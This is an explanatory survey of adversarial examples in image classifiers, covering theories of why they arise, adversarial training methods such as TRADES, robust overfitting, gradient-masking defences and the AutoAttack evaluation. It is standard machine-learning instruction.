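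Image size seems to matter in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares versions of the same kinds of image at several resolutions. In one dataset, the mean squared perturbation needed for an untargeted error fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. Some theorems predict this kind of fragility by showing that, for certain high-dimensional distributions, every decision boundary passes close to most of the data. But the paper finds that real images violate the assumptions of these theorems, because each class occupies a small region of the space. It leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such theorems cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

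### How much data robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggest that classifiers may have adversarial examples because their training sets are too small. They prove that in a simple model of data, a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. Ilyas and colleagues summarise the result as follows: one training example is enough for good accuracy, but robustness requires a number that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a small colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

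A simple case shows how an accurate classifier can have adversarial examples. Each of 3,072 input values is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 4. A learner sees a single example of the +1 class and uses it as the weight vector of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum, and the classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new examples. An attacker who can change each value by 0.3 moves every value in the direction that favors the wrong class. The effects of these changes add up instead of canceling, even where noise determines the sign of the weight, and accuracy falls to about half. If the learner averages 55 examples to get the weights, the same attack has almost no effect.

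Schmidt and colleagues report a similar gap on popular image datasets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also supports the importance of data. It studies networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, and concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images. But more data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust model and a standard one, and reports that extra data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images.

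Some of the extra data can do without labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts. In its simplest form, the split is

$$P\big[\exists\,\delta: f(x+\delta) \neq y\big] \;\le\; P\big[f(x) \neq y\big] + P\big[\exists\,\delta: f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\big] ,$$

where $P$ is the share of images for which the statement holds and $\delta$ is any perturbation within the budget. The first term on the right is the ordinary error. The second is the share of images on which some perturbation changes the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and measuring it takes no labels. Zhai and colleagues used unlabelled images to reduce this second part, and robust accuracy improved on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

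### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple setting, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. A shortage of data is therefore not the only possible cause of adversarial examples.

In their setting, with small numbers filled in, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. A hundred weak features each equal $0.2y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of all hundred has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

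An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can move the average of each weak feature from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$, after which their combined sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.6 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone has 90% accuracy with or without the attack. The best possible combination of all the features has 98.8% accuracy on clean inputs but only 6.7% under this attack.

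A better classifier cannot avoid this conflict. The weak features of attacked inputs of class +1 have exactly the same distribution as those of clean inputs of class −1. The two groups differ only in the strong feature, which is +1 for 90% of the attacked inputs and 10% of the clean ones. A classifier that labels attacked inputs +1 must give the same label to clean inputs that look identical, and these are at most nine times rarer. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most nine times its clean error, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 9% accuracy under attack. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) discusses this kind of example and stresses that the conflict remains even with unlimited data and an optimal classifier.

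Measurements on real networks fit this pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations. On its fitted curve, the perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about half as large, in L-infinity distance, as for one with 70%. The networks also differ in design, so this correlation doesn't show that higher accuracy itself reduces robustness.

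### The space between the classes

In that proof, random noise makes the two classes overlap, so even a clean input could have come from either. Photographs of different classes may not overlap in this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 16/255 apart in the L-infinity norm. This is twice the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so no altered image can be within that budget of two photographs with different labels.

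The paper proves that a classifier can use this gap. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the images of two classes, at least $2r$ apart, and let $\mathrm{dist}$ be the distance to the nearest image of a class. A suitable score is

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r} .$$

At an image of the positive class, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1. Moving $x$ changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so $f$ stays positive for any move shorter than $r$. The sign of $f$ is therefore correct on every image and on every perturbation of it smaller than $r$.

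So the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues describe occurs in their setting but isn't inevitable on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation size. However, the proof gives little guidance on how to find the robust classifier. Computing that classifier's score requires the distance to every image of a class, including images nobody has collected, whereas a network has to learn from a limited sample. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile one. In that case, adversarial training finds the robust classifier.

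Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the images a network confidently assigns to a class span so many dimensions that every photograph has some of them nearby. To generate such images for each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident, then estimated how many dimensions the results span. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and most of them would look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, as the argument predicts.

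It is harder to say whether the large regions cause the fragility, since a network may have smaller regions because it resists small changes. The calculation with idealised regions also doesn't fully explain the fragility. As the region grows to full dimension, its squared distance from a random point drops from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

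### Non-robust features

The weak features in the proof of Tsipras and colleagues are useful but easy to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain features of the same kind. They call any function $f$ of the image a feature. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

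$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

In the numbers above, a weak feature's correlation with the label is 0.2 before the attack and −0.2 after it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether that is a cat's ears or a faint pattern that no person notices. An adversarial perturbation would then reverse patterns that really are correlated with the class.

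To test this, they trained a network on patterns of this kind and little else:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image they picked a target class $t$, and ran 100 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network answer $t$.
3. They stored the altered image with the label $t$. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person the label is simply wrong.
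4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the second network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It would have learned nothing about real cats if the perturbations were only quirks of the first network.

With random targets, what a person sees in the picture is unrelated to the new label, although the perturbation may also strengthen visible features slightly. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh (2019), who found that this effect could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by always using the next class in the list as the target. Every training image is then labelled as the class after the one it visibly shows, so a network that had learned from the visible content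 would get every test image wrong. The network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy on the test.

The experiment also worked on a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups, where the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. These figures are harder to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 classes in the groups are dogs.

The result shows that adversarial perturbations contain information about the target class that holds for photographs the network has never seen, so they can't be only noise or overfitting. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

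In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image, changed it until its internal representation in an adversarially trained network matched that of $x$, and labelled the result with the class of $x$. As a control, they built a second training set the same way, using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each set with ordinary training.

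| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 (%) | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images made a classifier somewhat robust under ordinary training, so the data must be part of the cause of adversarial examples. At the larger perturbation limit, though, the classifier had less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

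Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that this account covers every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran (2019), who built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing. Perturbations can therefore exploit quirks of a single network as well as patterns in the data.

### Features that only some training methods use

All the networks in those experiments learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They used contrastive learning with SimCLR, masked image modelling (in which a network fills in hidden patches of an image) and a diffusion model (which learns to remove noise from images). They argue that a pattern can predict labels without containing much information about the picture. For example,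 if an attacker stamps the same mark on every picture of a cat in a training set, the mark is a useful feature in the sense that it predicts the label.

They took their datasets from the companion experiment, which rebuilt images from the representations of a robust or an ordinary supervised network, rather than using the relabelled images. They trained models on these datasets with four methods, supervised learning and three self-supervised ones. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Supervised networks did well on the non-robust features, but all three self-supervised methods did much worse.

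The effect also holds in reverse. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a SimCLR encoder, a new SimCLR encoder trained on them reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised network reached 18.7%, a diffusion model 13.7% and masked image modelling 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Some of that gap comes from how the attack works. Attacking the usual contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, attacking it without SimCLR's augmentations and projection head lowered it to 59.8%, and attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

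Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their standard is stricter than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who require only that a feature predict the label. SimCLR may also miss a faint pattern simply because its cropping and colour distortion destroy it, and a model that restores missing or noisy pixels may miss one because reproducing it barely reduces the model's error. The relabelling result therefore still holds for supervised classifiers, as does its explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between them. But there is now much less support for the broader claim that the data contain fragile patterns any good learner would use.

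The companion experiment also gave weaker results. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a supervised network trained on the rebuilt "robust" images. It scored 19.5% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% in the table, but only 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual budget. Without random flips and crops in training, the L2 score fell to 8.2%. Self-supervised encoders trained on such images had almost no robustness. Removing fragile features from the data, at least by this method, does not replace adversarial training.

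### Superposition

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activities. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. It can hold more features if the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ and has a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ from the layer's activity $h$ gives

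$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i) .$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one photograph, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing "cat" alone adds 0.1 to the reading, but changing all of them adds 1.1. As in the linear account, many small changes add up to a large one, and the overlap between features explains why so many unrelated inputs affect one answer.

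Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the superposition explanation on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which reduces vulnerability, also reduced the number of features stored. In these networks, changing either the number of stored features or the vulnerability therefore changed the other. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn about real classes from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

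Evidence from real classifiers is less direct because nobody can yet vary the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did. Another measure gave a conflicting result. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in use from how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's features, and found that this number can rise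 as networks become more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying only the last layer, where each class has a known direction. In a small linear network, they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between these directions, and the perturbations that PGD found matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks in 98% of cases when the training data forced both to arrange the directions in the same way, and in 5% when it did not. When the network had as many neurons as classes, the directions were at right angles and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

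They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For each attack, they compared how far the perturbation pushed the image towards each class with what the overlaps predict, leaving out the original class and the class the network chose after the attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 neurons, but those networks classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With 10 neurons, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

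Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Their transformer results suggest that it isn't, at least in the last layer. Widening the narrow layer from 2 neurons to 10 on CIFAR-10 cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat, according to the survey. The remaining vulnerability could come from interference in earlier layers, where nobody knows the features in advance, or from one of the other causes.

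## How does adversarial training work, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on its own adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most failed against stronger attacks. A robustness figure depends on both the network and the attack, so researchers took several years to agree on a standard test.

### The training loop

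Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big] .$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training alternates between them:

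1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 from a random start, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, keep their correct labels, and move the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
4. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

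Step 3 does not account for the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that attains it. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

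When the attack in step 2 is PGD, a loss near zero means only that PGD found no perturbation within the budget that fools the network on its training images. Such perturbations may still exist, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum.

Adversarial training requires a large enough network and a strong enough attack. Some small MNIST networks that learned to classify digits under ordinary training gave the same answer for every image under adversarial training. A network trained against FGSM with a large budget learns to resist only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and remains defenceless against PGD. Even a large network loses some accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

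A training step with seven attack steps and one weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. With ten attack steps, now a common choice, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The factor is less than eleven, the number of gradient computations, partly because an attack step needs no gradient for the weights.

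Fast adversarial training avoids most of this computation by using a single attack step. Its main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that fails this way in about half of its runs, and adds a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs tested. With the safeguard, a ResNet-18 reached 50.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack, compared with 50.5% for multi-step training. Four runs are a small sample for a failure that depends on chance, but they suggest that a network of this size may not need most of the extra gradient steps.

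### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, so their objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds one. It starts from a split of the robust error like that of Zhai and colleagues, but exact:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

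The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the fraction of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the fraction that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that belong alternately to two classes. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the points, and no perturbation changes its labels, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

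Neither error can serve directly as a training loss because both count mistakes and have no useful gradient. TRADES replaces them with smooth substitutes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x), p(x')\big) \Big] .$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the lists of class probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much this difference counts relative to a wrong answer on the clean image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the usual choice of $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ for two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$.

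Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. The total loss is 0.33 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.46 with $\beta = 6$. With $\beta = 6$, more than nine-tenths of the loss comes from the change in the probabilities. The second term alone would not be enough for training, because it is zero for a network that gives every image the same probabilities.

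Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight $\beta$ with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 increased robust accuracy only to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 81.7%. The first increase gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the second gained about 1.1.

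The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when $x' = x$, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that starts at the clean image cannot move. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first attack step. The second term contains no label $y$, so it can be computed on unlabelled images.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely lowers the test accuracy of an ordinary deep network, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training lowers robust accuracy. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD. It peaked at 56.8% soon after the 100th pass through the training images, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6%, even though the loss on perturbed training images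 kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. SVHN, in the table, is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Training images and budget | Best robust accuracy during training (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
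| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network regularly during training and keeping the most robust version. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. They had compared TRADES with a figure of 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so early stopping could account for most of that lead. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Their peak figures are slightly optimistic because they chose the best versions by accuracy on the test images instead of on a separate validation set.

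Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, smoother training schedules, and augmentations that mask part of an image or blend two images. None did better than early stopping, and larger networks overfitted too. Only additional unlabelled data sometimes produced a more robust network than early stopping did, although the results varied widely from one pass to the next. This fits the theoretical results that robustness needs more training examples than accuracy does.

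### Defences that hid their gradients

Defensive distillation had shown that a network can seem robust because its gradient is useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common this was in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attack without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design spoiled the gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set by the original papers.

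Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences that hid their gradients, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the one that was only partly broken. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the original papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

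The broken defences spoiled the gradient in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues had an attack for each. Some put each image through a processing step $g$ that has no usable derivative, such as a filter meant to remove perturbations. Such a step changes the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$ and its derivative is roughly that of a function that leaves the image alone. The attacker computes the classifier's answer with $g$ in place, but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

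$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, which made each gradient noisy, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The remaining defences ran the image through a long chain of repeated computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker instead searches over a different set of variables, chosen to produce images that the chain leaves unchanged, so the gradient can skip the chain.

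Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should do at least as well unless its search gets stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Mądry and colleagues point out that changing each value by half the brightness range is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey.
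- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

These checks take little effort and are still needed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on attacks on voting, gave an iterative attack a budget of 255/255, enough to replace the whole picture, yet one ResNet-20 still had an accuracy of 16%. In one case, the one-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to zero at this budget while no iterative attack did, so both the first and third signs on the list were present. The attacks failed because of the cross-entropy loss they used.

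Athalye and colleagues do not claim that the five signs cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

### AutoAttack

Until 2020, most researchers tested their defences with attacks they had configured themselves. To use PGD, they had to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced these choices with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that use the same settings for every network.

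Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole budget, so it explores widely at first. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far to refine that result.

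The first version of APGD maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand gradient masking, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y}{Z_{\text{first}} - Z_{\text{third}}} ,$$

where $Z(x)_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $Z_{\text{first}}$ and $Z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10 for "cat", which is correct, 8 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", with the other classes lower. The DLR loss is $(8-10)/(10-2) = -0.25$. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the network gives the same answers and the DLR loss is still −0.25. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, however, vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and runs it against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest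 scores.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as DeepFool does, and also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes in up to 5,000 queries and uses only the scores the network returns. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and Hein retested 49 networks from recent papers, leaving out defences that use randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and the remaining one differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The following table includes the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, as well as three from Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).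 All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Network | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.9 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
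| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The first two networks lost about three points each, so their original figures were only slightly too high. The other three show why a single attack isn't enough. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy hardly lowered accuracy because the gradient was almost entirely zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed completely, and Square Attack did better than all the gradient attacks, which is one of the five signs of a hidden gradient.

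Fixing the attacks in advance makes results comparable and prevents a defence's designers from weakening the test, even by accident. But the designers then know which attacks their defence will face, and a new kind of defence may defeat all four without being robust. Croce and Hein therefore call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences. A stronger test would add an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

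RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network, so it also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's checks suggest that its accuracy figure is too high. RobustBench largely excludes defences with random components or non-differentiable steps. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 table, for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, held 98 robust networks in 2026.

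### Unlabelled and generated images

Apart from better training procedures, most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from more training images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues both used unlabelled images with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a classifier supplies instead of a person. The method of Uesato and colleagues is called UAT++. Pseudo-labelling for robust training works in three steps:

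1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Let this classifier label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The standard classifier has no robustness, but it only has to label clean images, which it does more accurately than a robust classifier would. If it is right 95% of the time, 950 of every 1,000 pseudo-labels are correct, and the new network can use those images to learn to resist perturbations.

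*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a version of this method with the TRADES loss. For an unlabelled image $\tilde{x}$ and its perturbed copy $\tilde{x}'$, the loss is

$$L\big(\theta, \tilde{x}, \hat{y}\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde{x}') \,\|\, p_{\text{std}}(\tilde{x})\big) ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label, $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p_{\text{std}}$ gives the standard classifier's probabilities and $p_\theta$ those of the new network. The second term pulls the new network's answer on the perturbed image towards the standard classifier's answer on the clean one.

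In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 comparison, the network of Carmon and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy, 59.5%, with 89.7% clean accuracy. UAT++ had 56.0% robust accuracy and 86.5% clean accuracy. TRADES without extra data had 53.1% and 84.9%, so extra images were associated with higher accuracy on both measures. The networks and training procedures also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

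Generated images avoid the need to collect more photographs. A generative model learns from the CIFAR-10 training images and then produces as many new ones as needed. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a 2021 paper by Gowal and colleagues, trained a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, on data that included 100 million generated images. The network has 58.5% robust accuracy in an older copy of the RobustBench table, reproduced in *Initial Query*. That is eight points higher than the ResNet-18 with multi-step training that served as a benchmark for fast adversarial training. It is also within about a point of the larger network of Carmon and colleagues, without any extra real photographs.

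### Scaling and the CIFAR-10 record

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger networks can take this approach. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the TRADES weight). The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but $E$ remains whatever their size. In the full version of the formula, $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images, and better images lower the loss that remains. In the runs behind the formula, the network saw almost every generated image only once, which leaves little opportunity for robust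 overfitting.

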